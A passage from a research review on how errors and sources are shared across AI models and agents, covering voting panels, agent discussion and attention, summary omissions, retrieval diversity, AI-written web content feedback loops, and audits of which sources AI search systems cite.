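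The 87% figure for Colombian law suggests misconceptions, since guesses would have scattered over the three wrong options. But some of the hardest questions failed for other reasons. Two were about a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and one depended on a 2024 court ruling too recent for the models' training. Another had a contradictory answer option, "thirty percent (10%)". An agent that could look up the resolution and the ruling might well have answered those three questions correctly. If every agent relied on the same summary of them, however, the agents would share that summary's errors instead of a gap in knowledge.

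In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tried to measure how much of the overlap in models' errors comes from the difficulty of the items. Nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, read pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their majority label as correct. He treated a pair as harder if the labellers disagreed more about it. He then simulated nine judges that had the models' error rates at each level of difficulty but erred independently.

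The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time and the real one 72.0%. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap when it was divided into three levels, and 13.5% when divided into ten. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, they would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In about half of these 51 cases, the models saw a contradiction where people saw none, which looks like a shared misconception about what counts as a contradiction.

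Kohli may have underestimated the role of difficulty, because the pairs people disagree on aren't necessarily the ones models find hard. Some of the models' "errors" may also be defensible readings, since he deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed.

### What a vote among models is worth

Several of these experiments compared a majority vote with the best single model.

| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
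|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The first row is from Manrique and colleagues and the others are from Kohli. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, but whether it helps depends on the alternative. Their vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored only 75%, so someone who doesn't know which model is best would gain a lot from the vote. The vote did not provide the benefit of 15 separate opinions, however. Fifteen independent models, each right 75% of the time, would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time.

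Kohli's nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes on the first set, by the formula given earlier. The figure for people ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across the three tests, so they also share errors, but less. The comparison somewhat favours people because the human majority defines the correct answer.

Even a few independent votes can be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling products in online shops, used a panel of 21 judges built from several models and several prompts. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed each of its members.

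Repeated runs of one model add much less independent judgment than different models do. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on yes-or-no tasks such as checking a claim against evidence or deciding whether a program is correct. They estimated "latent" correlations, which are correlations between the models' underlying inclinations to approve or reject an item and are higher than the correlations between their votes. The median was 1.00 for repeated runs of the same model. The average was about 0.6 for publicly downloadable models from different families (a family is a group of models built from a common base).

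Li and Hai also give the error that remains in a majority vote however many models take part. If each model is right with probability $p$ and the latent correlation is $\rho$, the remaining error is

$$\varepsilon=\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p=0.8$ and $\rho=0.6$, this is about 14%. An unlimited supply of different models would therefore reduce the error rate from 20% to 14%, while repeated runs of one model would leave it at about 20%.

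### The forecasting result

Spiro (2026) reports a much higher figure in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was no lower when he removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise.

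The conclusion doesn't follow from the number, because both errors are measured against the same outcome, which raises their correlation even when the forecasters are independent. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters each toss their own coin to choose a forecast. If the event is going to happen, each forecasts either 85% or 45%. If it isn't, each forecasts either 55% or 15%. The correlation between their errors is 0.75, although their coin tosses are independent. A thousand such forecasters would be extremely useful, because their average would be about 65% for every event that happens and 35% for every event that doesn't. Each one alone would be about as accurate as Claude Sonnet was in Spiro's test.

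The human figure is also inconclusive, because Spiro took it from earlier research instead of measuring individual forecasters on the same questions. All three models overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of shared error. They may have learned some of their biases from people. The errors human forecasters made before ChatGPT's release varied by topic in much the same way as the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87, but this comparison covers only five topics.

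### Agents that see one another's choices

The cleanest test of interaction between agents used the same model and documents for every agent. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, gave 1,000 agents the titles and abstracts of all 114 research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. Each agent was a fresh run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could choose any number of articles to read in full. Half the agents saw how many earlier agents in their community of 100 had chosen each article, and the other half did not.

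| | No counts | Counts visible |
|---|---|---|
| Average articles chosen per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Articles chosen by at least one agent | 90 | 73 |
| Average Gini coefficient within a community | 0.753 | 0.844 |

Agents that saw the counts chose fewer articles and concentrated on the popular ones. Choosing fewer articles doesn't explain the concentration, because the Gini coefficients barely changed when Chupilkin randomly trimmed every community's choices to the same total.

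The agents without counts also show the effect of a shared model alone. If 500 agents had each picked 17 articles at random, together they would almost certainly have picked all 114. These agents left 24 unread, and all of them chose the same favourite.

The two halves ranked the articles almost identically, with a correlation of 0.95, so the counts mostly strengthened preferences that the agents already had. But counts could also make articles popular by chance. In a second experiment, Chupilkin gave randomly selected articles a head start of five selections, and later agents chose those articles 60% of the time and the others 14%. A search service that ranks pages by how often agents open them could likewise give lasting prominence to a page that had a lucky start. The agents only made reading lists, however, so the experiment does not show what they would have concluded from the articles.

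### Agents that discuss a question

Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) studied agents' conclusions in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*. They had groups of 25 agents discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration and whether politics should move to the left. Each agent had a role, such as nurse or shop owner, and an assigned opinion, with equal numbers for and against. In every round, the agents read previous arguments from some or all of the others and wrote a reply. A separate model then rated the opinion in each reply.

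Fadel and colleagues paired every group with a solo run, in which the same agents reread only their own last reply. In the solo runs, the variance of opinions fell by 44% on average over ten rounds, and nearly all of the fall came by the second round. The agents had not read each other's replies, so this loss came from the model, which presumably drifted from the assigned opinions towards its default ones. Without the solo runs, this loss would have been wrongly attributed to discussion. In the groups, the variance fell by 70% to 86%, depending on which agents could read which others' replies, and it ended lower than in the matching solo run in 98 of 108 cases.

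In 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that still had an opinion ended on the same side, and on average the groups' opinions became more extreme instead of settling on a compromise. But the models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and an agent may give up an opinion its prompt assigned more easily than one it reached from evidence.

### Limited attention and persistent beliefs

In the models of feedback described earlier, a group goes wrong when one source keeps too much influence. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, add that agents may read only a few of the sources they could read. In their model, agent $i$ gives source $j$ a share of its attention

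$$C_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k s_{ik}^{1/\beta}}$$

The score $s_{ij}$ is higher if the agent has seen more from that source and if the source is more prominent in the network. The width of attention, $\beta$, determines how evenly the agent divides its attention among sources. Suppose three sources have scores of 4, 2 and 1. With $\beta=1$, they get 57%, 29% and 14% of the agent's attention. With $\beta=0.3$, they get 90%, 9% and 1%. In the experiments, each agent saw only the smallest set of sources that made up 90% of its attention, so at $\beta=0.3$ it would read only the top-scoring source.

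In one test, Liu and colleagues gave each of 24 agents a different clue to a puzzle, and the most prominent agent confidently gave a wrong answer. With narrow attention, the group followed that agent. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points in this test and by 61 points in a game where villagers try to identify a hidden werewolf. When the researchers removed the misleading agent, narrow attention no longer caused a collapse.

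All the agents were copies of the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the misleading agent was no less capable than the others. Narrow attention here is like a search tool that returns only its top result, which does no harm when that result is right. But the researchers set the width of attention, so the experiment doesn't show how widely agents would read if they chose for themselves.

A belief can also persist after its original source is gone. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told agents how many of their ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. An agent became likely to accept a plausible claim once three expert peers had accepted it, but it took about nine peers if they were described as unreliable. In networks of 30 agents, Banerjee and Moghaddas gradually added permanent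 believers until a claim took hold, then gradually removed them. Every agent still accepted the claim after all the permanent believers were gone. The difference between the pressure needed to establish a belief and the pressure needed to keep it was largest for implausible claims.

This suggests that correcting a shared summary might not undo an error that agents have already repeated to one another. The evidence is thin, however. Banerjee and Moghaddas used two small models, and their agents saw only how many peers agreed, with no evidence that might give them a reason to change their minds, such as a thermometer reading.

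### Same documents or different ones

Few experiments directly test the effect of shared sources. Such a test would run many copies of one model on the same questions and keep them from reading one another's output. Half the copies would get the same documents, and the other half would each get different ones.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the closest tests of this question. The researchers gave each of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B a different passage. Only two passages contained the evidence needed to answer the question. In each of five rounds, every agent chose one peer to consult. The agents often kept returning to the same peer, although the useful passages went to different agents each time, and they did worse than agents that picked a peer at random. Giving agents different documents is therefore not enough if they can't find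 out who has the relevant one. But the experiment had no group in which all ten agents read the same passages, so it can't show how much independence the different passages created.

Li and Hai found that repeated runs of one model on the same text gave nearly the same votes. This indirectly suggests that copies of a model probably need different inputs to make independent mistakes. If so, shared sources would matter especially when many agents run on one popular model. The result may apply less to long research tasks, where one early difference in a search query can lead two runs to different pages.

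Tests of different models don't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of the source either. Li and Hai's models all read the same evidence when they checked a claim, so a misleading passage could have caused the same error in models that had little else in common.

### Changing the prompt or the persona

Fadel and colleagues tested three ways of prompting agents to keep their own views. The most effective hid the other agents' names, merged near-duplicate arguments and asked each agent for its opinion twice, reversing the order of the two sides the second time. An agent could change its opinion only if both answers moved in the same direction. This method kept more variety of opinion than ordinary discussion in 84 of 108 runs. The average final variance was 0.226, compared with 0.113 in ordinary discussion and 0.573 at the start. All three methods mostly delayed the loss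 of variety, by about a round at best.

Giving agents personas is another easy remedy. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) compared it with using a mix of models. Groups of 48 agents judged statements about medicines, such as that terbutaline treats asthma, and then saw how their neighbours had answered. When all the agents ran on the same model and differed only in a label such as "mathematician" or "chemist", 65% of the runs began in complete agreement. The personas made agents change their answers more often but had no significant effect on how much agreement changed during discussion.

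The researchers then introduced 14 specialist versions of the model, each with extra training in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity. At the start, only about 70% of the agents gave the most common answer, which was much more disagreement than personas had produced. Discussion raised that share by 17 to 19 percentage points, removing more than half of the disagreement, but the groups still agreed less than they had with personas. Giving each specialist the matching label made no detectable difference. Some of the added variety was surely added error, since the statements were either true or false.

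### Mixing models

Other evidence also favours changing the model over changing the prompt. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. But choosing models from different families is a crude way to reduce shared error. After controlling for the models' ability and the type of task, Li and Hai found no clear effect of family on how often models approved the same bad items.

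Lower correlation does not always prevent much shared error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they both accept a false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

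One study tested 15 open-weight models, using a simple classifier to infer each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the gain is so small. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, and fully independent errors would still leave 4%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower it to 4.2%. Choosing a more accurate second model can therefore help more than choosing one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

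Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check for shared errors that needs no answer key. For example, one asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must both have gotten the same question wrong. The check can't detect a consistent error, such as both models answering no to the first question and yes to the second.

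### Changing who reads whom

Better ways of counting votes have helped only modestly. Kohli tested established methods that give more weight to more reliable judges, and they closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Li and Hai adjusted the number of approvals needed to accept an item, which reduced the total loss from errors by about 16%. Most of that reduction came from accounting for whether wrongly accepting an item was worse than wrongly rejecting one, and less than a fifth from allowing for shared errors.

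Changing what agents read before they answer had larger effects. Choi and colleagues added a rule that favours peers an agent has rarely consulted, and it outperformed both random choice and a prompt that asked agents to explore. Liu and colleagues gave each source a penalty that rises when many agents read it and lowers its share of their attention. In the puzzle with a misleading leader, this raised the group's accuracy from 10% to 61% over several rounds. In the werewolf game, which had fewer rounds, accuracy rose only from 5% to 18%. A search service could do something similar by showing a source to fewer agents as it becomes more popular.

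## Laboratory tests of what retrieval and summarising leave out

The experiments above mostly compared agents and paid less attention to how the text they read was selected or condensed. But if a summary of the bus lane evaluation omits the sentence about evening buses, no mix of models or voting rule can recover it.

### What summaries drop

Public consultations are a good test of what summaries leave out, because they produce many short texts that disagree. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, summarised samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one question and rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers trained a small judge model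 on those ratings, then used it to score how well summaries by 18 models represented the individual opinions they were based on.

The 18 models consistently under-represented minority viewpoints. The order in which a model received the opinions also made a difference.

However, the scores come from the judge, which agrees only moderately with people. Its correlation with human judgments is about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model in the same comparison. But if the judge tends to underrate unusual opinions, all 18 models will look biased in the same way.

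What counts as under-representation is also partly a choice. Suppose 270 of 300 residents support a bus lane and 30 oppose it because delivery vans can no longer stop. A ten-sentence summary that gave the opponents one sentence would be proportionate, but a council that wanted to know what could go wrong might prefer three sentences on their objection.

One likely cause of the problem is repetition. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) points out that many summarising systems treat frequent views as the important ones, and that models can drift towards a consensus conflicting sources don't support. Position also matters because, according to *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), many models ignore material from the middle of a source, where a caveat in an eighty-page evaluation may well be.

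Summaries also lose qualifications. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that Peters and Chin-Yee examined about 4,900 summaries that ten widely used models had written of scientific texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the original texts did, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to overgeneralise. Other researchers found that summaries of medical evidence sometimes left out details such as the subtype of a disease, which makes a result seem to apply to more patients than it does.

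Checking each sentence of a summary against its source can miss what the summary leaves out. The sentence "The bus lane cut journey times by four minutes" may match the evaluation without telling the reader that nobody timed the evening buses. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* argues that a research report can present mixed evidence as decisive even when every claim in it is supported.

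Qualifications are sometimes already missing from a paper's abstract, before any model summarises it. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) had a model judge how strongly papers stated their main result. In some fields, the model usually judged the statement to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section. The test used one model and one publisher's journals, but the problem is common because an agent that can't get past a paywall often has only the abstract.

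Other results are more favourable. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that the summaries were broadly accurate and reduced political bias, though with some small shifts. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% got right-leaning summaries and 1% left-leaning ones. Among neutral articles on gender and diversity, 14% got left-leaning summaries and 3% right-leaning ones. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), doctors who read summaries of headache research gave "absence of errors and omissions" as a reason for suspecting that AI had written one. The doctors were guessing, so their reason reflects AI's reputation as well as its performance.

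These findings don't necessarily conflict with the others. Overgeneralising usually means leaving words out rather than adding false ones, so a summary can claim too much without containing obvious mistakes.

### Does looking things up widen the answers?

A summary can only remove variety from its sources, but an agent that reads one may still give more varied answers than it would from memory. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured this variety by counting the distinct claims that models make about a topic.

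They gave each model 200 differently worded requests per topic, such as a request for an essay. A second model went through the answers three sentences at a time and split them into separate claims. Software then put two claims in the same group if each implied the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "The fall of the Berlin Wall happened in 1989" belong in the same group. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" gets its own group, because neither of the other two implies that it fell in November. Finally, the researchers calculated the effective number of claims, using the formula given earlier for the effective number of sources.

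Comparing samples is fair only if they are equally complete. Wright and colleagues estimated completeness from how many claims appeared only once or twice, since many rare claims suggest that more remain to be found. They then randomly discarded claims from the more complete samples until those samples matched the least complete one.

The study covered 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between late 2022 and 2025. The 155 topics ranged from nuclear weapons to historical events and public figures in 12 countries. Each model answered once from memory and once with retrieval, which produced 1.7 million answers and 70 million claims. For comparison, the researchers counted the claims in up to 40 top Google results for each topic.

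| Source of the claims | Average effective number of claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Models answering from memory | 940 |
| The same models with retrieval | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Top Google results | 3,110 |

Newer models gave more varied answers in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This counts against the idea that models are steadily narrowing what people can learn. Part of the rise may come from more detailed answers, though, because the strict grouping counts an added month or place as a new claim. Smaller models also gave more varied answers than larger ones, but the study didn't measure accuracy, so some of the variety in both results could be error.

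No model matched the web search, which was 18.7% more varied than GPT-5. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a news release about the study, misreported this as GPT-5 being at least 18.7% less varied than Google. The correct figure is about 16%, because the difference is now a percentage of the larger number. The error is small, but anyone who relies on the release instead of the paper will repeat it.

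Answers from a model's memory were less varied than search results. Retrieval closed about 30% of the average gap, even though all 200 answers on a topic drew on the same 20 web pages. Relying on shared sources can therefore give more variety than relying on a model's memory, but less than reading the pages themselves.

Some of the remaining gap comes from the design. The models could draw on half as many pages as the search comparison, and each answer used at most 1,000 tokens of that text. An agent that reads dozens of pages in full might do better. But the count for search is a minimum, because its sample was usually less complete than the models' samples.

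Retrieval also helped more for general topics and topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for the rest. Wright and colleagues, who ran their searches from the US, found that retrieval helped more for countries with more varied search results, with a correlation of 0.73.

The researchers also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. The claims represented the English articles significantly better for five of the eight countries, and the local-language articles significantly better for none. Someone who asks in English about an event in one of these countries is therefore more likely to get the account that English speakers wrote.

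Kirsten and colleagues found that every model they tested named more valid people when users asked for alternatives than when they just repeated the question. But repeatedly asking for new names can also produce invalid ones, which made up 71% of those from one older model, Qwen 2.5.

### How early finds steer a research agent

In Wright and colleagues' experiment, software picked the passages, but a research agent writes its own queries, and what it reads first can affect what it looks for next. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Search Shapes Conclusions* by giving an agent the same documents in two different orders.

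One experiment used a publicly available research agent, Open Deep Research, and 36 debatable claims, each with a fixed pool of documents for and against. The agent researched each claim twice, once with a search tool that favoured supporting documents and once with one that favoured opposing documents. Both runs began with the same query and used the same random draws, so any later difference came from the order of the search results. By the fourth search, the agent was writing different queries in 64% of the paired runs and had opened a different sequence of documents in 75%.

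Each document had a score from −1 (against the claim) to 1 (for it). After two searches, the average score of the documents read differed by 0.58 between the two versions, more than a quarter of the range. In a test on 200 medical questions, with four searches each, the difference was 0.24. Few real search engines sort pages by the side they take, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

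These results also describe only what the agent read, because Xiao and colleagues did not score the final reports. A careful agent might notice that its first six sources all agreed and look for one that disagreed, or say in its report that the evidence was one-sided.

When there are many agents, errors cancel out only if they differ between runs, so it matters whether these effects repeat. Xiao and colleagues ran 4,800 searches, varying whether the agent chose the documents or they were picked at random, and whether the agent decided when to stop or the search ended after ten rounds. Agents that decided for themselves stopped after about five rounds.

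The effect of the agent's choice of documents was moderately repeatable across three runs (about 0.68, where 1 means perfectly consistent), while the effect of its decision to stop was barely repeatable (0.10). Using many copies of one agent would therefore probably average out the effects of stopping too early, but the copies would share much of the bias in what they choose to open.

The study's main proposal is a correction that predicts the score of every document in the pool, including those the agent never opened, then adjusts the prediction using the documents the agent did open. Among those, documents the agent was unlikely to choose get more weight, much as a pollster gives more weight to groups that rarely answer. With Open Deep Research, the corrected estimate was 60% closer to the average of the whole pool than a simple average of the documents read.

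Most of that improvement came from the prediction, which reduced the error by 58% even without any of the agent's reading. The correction also requires a complete list of the documents and the probability that the agent would open each one. A company could record both for its own archive, but nobody has such a list for the open web.

### When answers become sources

The tests described so far used a fixed pool of documents. On the web, people publish articles based on AI answers, and search tools can then retrieve those articles. *RAG Collapse* simulated this for 1,019 questions, most of them requests for lists, such as the best video games of all time.

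The simulation started with real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for each question in January 2026. A model answered each question ten times from these pages. It then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles, with instructions not to change the answer, and these articles joined or replaced the original pages. The model answered ten more times from the new set, and the process repeated for 10 to 30 rounds. The researchers counted a list question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same items, and any other question as collapsed when the answers were paraphrases of one another.

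Here are the results for 101 list questions with GPT-5.2 Chat.

| How the new articles entered | Collapsed at the start | Collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| They replaced every page in each round | 3% | 88% |
| One article replaced one page in each round | 3% | 88% |
| One article joined the pool in each round, and a search tool chose what to read | 2% | 77% |

Of the 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed, but there was no similar collapse in a control without new articles.

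The content of the answers also changed. At the start, all ten answers about video games included *Half-Life*, but by the tenth round none did. In general, an item that appeared in every early answer had a 7–10% chance of disappearing, and items that appeared in only a few answers disappeared much more often.

When a new article replaced just one original page, 23% of the list questions had collapsed by the next round, compared with 29% when new articles replaced all the pages. The model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, other AI-written pages 9.4% and human-written pages 7.4%. Its articles answered the question more directly, but even among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, it cited its own almost three times as often as the others. The experiment can't show whether the model favours its own style or agrees with its own conclusions.

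Graphite, the firm whose researchers ran the study, sells advice on how to be visible in AI answers, so a finding that one page can change those answers is good for its business. But the study reports its procedure in detail, including changes that made collapse less likely. For example, early versions used the model's raw answers as pages, which led to faster collapse, and the researchers switched to full articles to make the test fairer.

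A bigger limitation is that the simulation assumes nobody else publishes anything while the model's articles accumulate. A question that starts with ten pages has about 30 more by the end of the search version, all written by the same model to answer that exact question. Two of the three versions also assume that the search tool will find the new articles. On the real web, other writers add facts of their own, and search companies may filter out near-duplicates. About two in five of the pages ChatGPT cited for these questions already looked AI-written, yet very few of the list questions had collapsed at the start.

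In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) ran a related experiment on search results instead of answers. They started with 1,000 factual questions and ten web pages for each. They then had a small model, GPT-5-nano, write 20 more pages per question by combining several of the originals and adding keywords, as a cheap content farm might. They added these pages one at a time and recorded how many reached the top ten, using either a traditional ranker that matches words or a language model that judges relevance.

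| AI-written share of the pool | Share of top ten, word matching | Share of top ten, model ranking | Correct answers, word matching | Correct answers, model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69% | 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 68% | 70% |

AI-written pages made up a larger share of the top ten pages than of the pool, while accuracy barely changed. Yu and colleagues call this "deceptively healthy" because anyone who monitors only accuracy would miss the shift. They infer from the AI-written share that source diversity collapsed, but they did not count distinct sources or claims. The excess is also smaller than it first appears, because ten pages chosen at random from a pool that is 67% AI-written would also be about 67% AI-written.

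The new pages were more reliable than the originals, with about 67% containing the correct answer compared with 52%. Each new page combined several pages, much like the ensemble discussed earlier, in which pooling many estimates improved a shared judgment. The danger is that ten such pages look like ten independent sources when they all draw on the same few originals.

In a second test, the added pages contained deliberately altered names and numbers. The language model kept nearly all of these pages out of the top ten. Word matching gave them up to 24% of the top ten places, but the model that wrote the answers almost never cited them, and accuracy fell only from 68% to 66%.

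This simulation also assumes that no new human writing appears. Unlike *RAG Collapse*, it has no feedback loop, because none of the AI-written pages are based on the system's own answers. Each question has a single reference answer, so the simulation can't show whether a range of valid answers would have narrowed.

### Several models instead of one

If a model's output narrows when the model reuses it, adding other models' output might slow the narrowing. Hodel and West tested this for training rather than retrieval in the experiment described earlier. Groups of up to 16 small models retrained on their pooled output, and groups of four did best.

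The models began as identical copies and differed only in which part of a set of Wikipedia articles they trained on. In each round, every model read short passages of its original text and wrote continuations. The researchers mixed all the continuations, divided them equally among the models and retrained the models on them.

Hodel and West think variety helps because a model learns little from text it could have written itself, while another model's text may contain something new. The benefit grew when they used larger models, with 16 models doing better over ten rounds than four. Making the writing more random, an easier way to add variety, had little effect on the best number of models.

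The design makes it hard to credit the benefit to variety alone, because with 16 models, each one trains on a sixteenth of the text and so takes in less of the deteriorating material in every round. Hodel and West accept that this is part of the benefit, though their further tests suggest that the amount of data can't explain all of it. They also measured how well the models predicted text rather than how many different claims they made, so a group of models could predict Wikipedia well and still leave out the same minority views.

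It is also unclear whether using several models would preserve variety in retrieval. In *RAG Collapse*, nine separate runs of a question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch ended with different names, so services with separate pools of documents might each settle on one list without all settling on the same one. But the paper also cites a simulation by Wang and colleagues in which different models' answers converged over time as they wrote to and read from a shared database. Using several models may therefore do little to preserve variety if they all retrieve one another's pages.

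## Audits of which sources AI search systems use

Several of the simulations above assume that AI systems keep reading the same pages. To check whether the systems people use do this, researchers audit them by asking each one many questions and recording the sources it shows.

### What an audit can see

An auditor chooses the question and sees the answer with its citations, but usually can't see the steps in between. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* that a citation list doesn't record which documents the system retrieved or read. Google says it may run several related searches to produce one AI answer, and outsiders can't see which ones. Mehri and colleagues sell measurements of this kind, but their point about citation lists doesn't depend on their own data.

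Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots for *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. The logs contained search queries and results as well as citations.

| | Search results per prompt | Share of results that the chatbot cited |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43.2 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 16.6 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 40.7 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 14.4 | 34.1% |

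An auditor who saw only the citations would have missed about two thirds of DeepSeek's results and nearly all of Grok's. The uncited results probably also affected the answers. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported by an uncited result but not by the cited pages. Some of these claims may have come from training, since a matching page doesn't prove that the model used it.

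Even these logs don't show the index behind the results. If the transport authority's evaluation of a bus lane never appears, an auditor can't tell whether the index lacks it or the ranking put it too low.

How the auditor accesses the system also matters. When Amani and colleagues sent 1,000 prompts through companies' developer interfaces, ten websites supplied 47.8% of the search results for OpenAI's model, compared with 21.3% in the donated ChatGPT conversations. The prompts and model versions also differed, so the interface may not explain the whole gap. But many agents run through developer interfaces, so audits of consumer chatbots may describe those agents poorly.

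### Different systems cite different sources

For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) spent the 18 days before the US midterm elections of November 2026 asking five AI models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model per race each day. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. Among news outlets, GPT relied most on AP News, Claude on Yahoo, Gemini on PBS and Grok on the *New York Times*.

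The systems already differed in what they searched for. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%, while GPT and Gemini hardly searched for polls at all. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites and almost a fifth to candidates' sites. Claude almost never cited either kind of site and relied mainly on news.

Some of the difference between two models is chance, because even one system cites different sources when asked the same question twice. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) asked four AI search systems the same commercial questions in German up to ten times within a day. The simple overlap defined earlier averaged 0.32 to 0.43 between two runs of the same system, depending on the product category.

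Two lists of ten sources have an overlap of 0.33 if they share five sources, and below 0.1 if they share at most one. So if Miyazaki and Thompson measured overlap in the same way, the sources differed far more between models than between repeated runs of one system. The comparison is rough because the questions were so different. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) directly compared conventional Google search, Gemini and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its results. The three gave dissimilar lists of sources, which differed much more than the lists from two runs of the same system.

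Chance also explains most of what looks like change over time. Mehri and colleagues ran 100 queries on ChatGPT three times on each of 12 occasions over six days. The overlap in cited websites was 0.304 between runs on the same occasion and 0.279 between runs on different days. An auditor who ran each query only once a day would have seen a lot of turnover and couldn't have told how much was real change.

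Overlap figures are easy to misread. Schulte and colleagues describe a day-to-day overlap of 0.35 as about 65% of sources changing, but if the two days' lists are equally long, about half of each list stays the same. Overlap figures also depend on the denominator. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews cited 44.4% of the pages in the top five conventional results for medical questions. The overlap in the same data is 20% by the simple measure, because the Overviews also cited many other pages.

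Models from one company can be much more alike than this. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) compared models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google, and those from the same provider cited very similar news sites. This is probably because a provider's models share a search tool, whereas Google's three products each select pages differently. If so, giving some agents a different model from the same company would do little to vary what they read.

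### How concentrated the citations are

Even when AI search systems have few sources in common, each may rely heavily on a few sites. The largest study of concentration is *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, by Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025). They sent 55,936 queries, mostly about trending topics, to six AI search systems and to Google and Bing. All six AI systems spread citations slightly more evenly over websites than the conventional engines did, as measured by the Gini coefficient. Of all the sites in the study, 37% appeared only in AI answers and 38% in both kinds of search.

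However, the evidence for greater evenness is weak. Only Gemini and Grok differed significantly from both conventional engines. ChatGPT differed significantly only from Google, and the other three systems didn't differ significantly from either. Gemini gave no citations in 38% of its answers, and Grok gave none in 82%. A system that cites little has fewer chances to cite the same source repeatedly. Even so, Wikipedia made up 41% of Gemini's citations to sites with a credibility rating.

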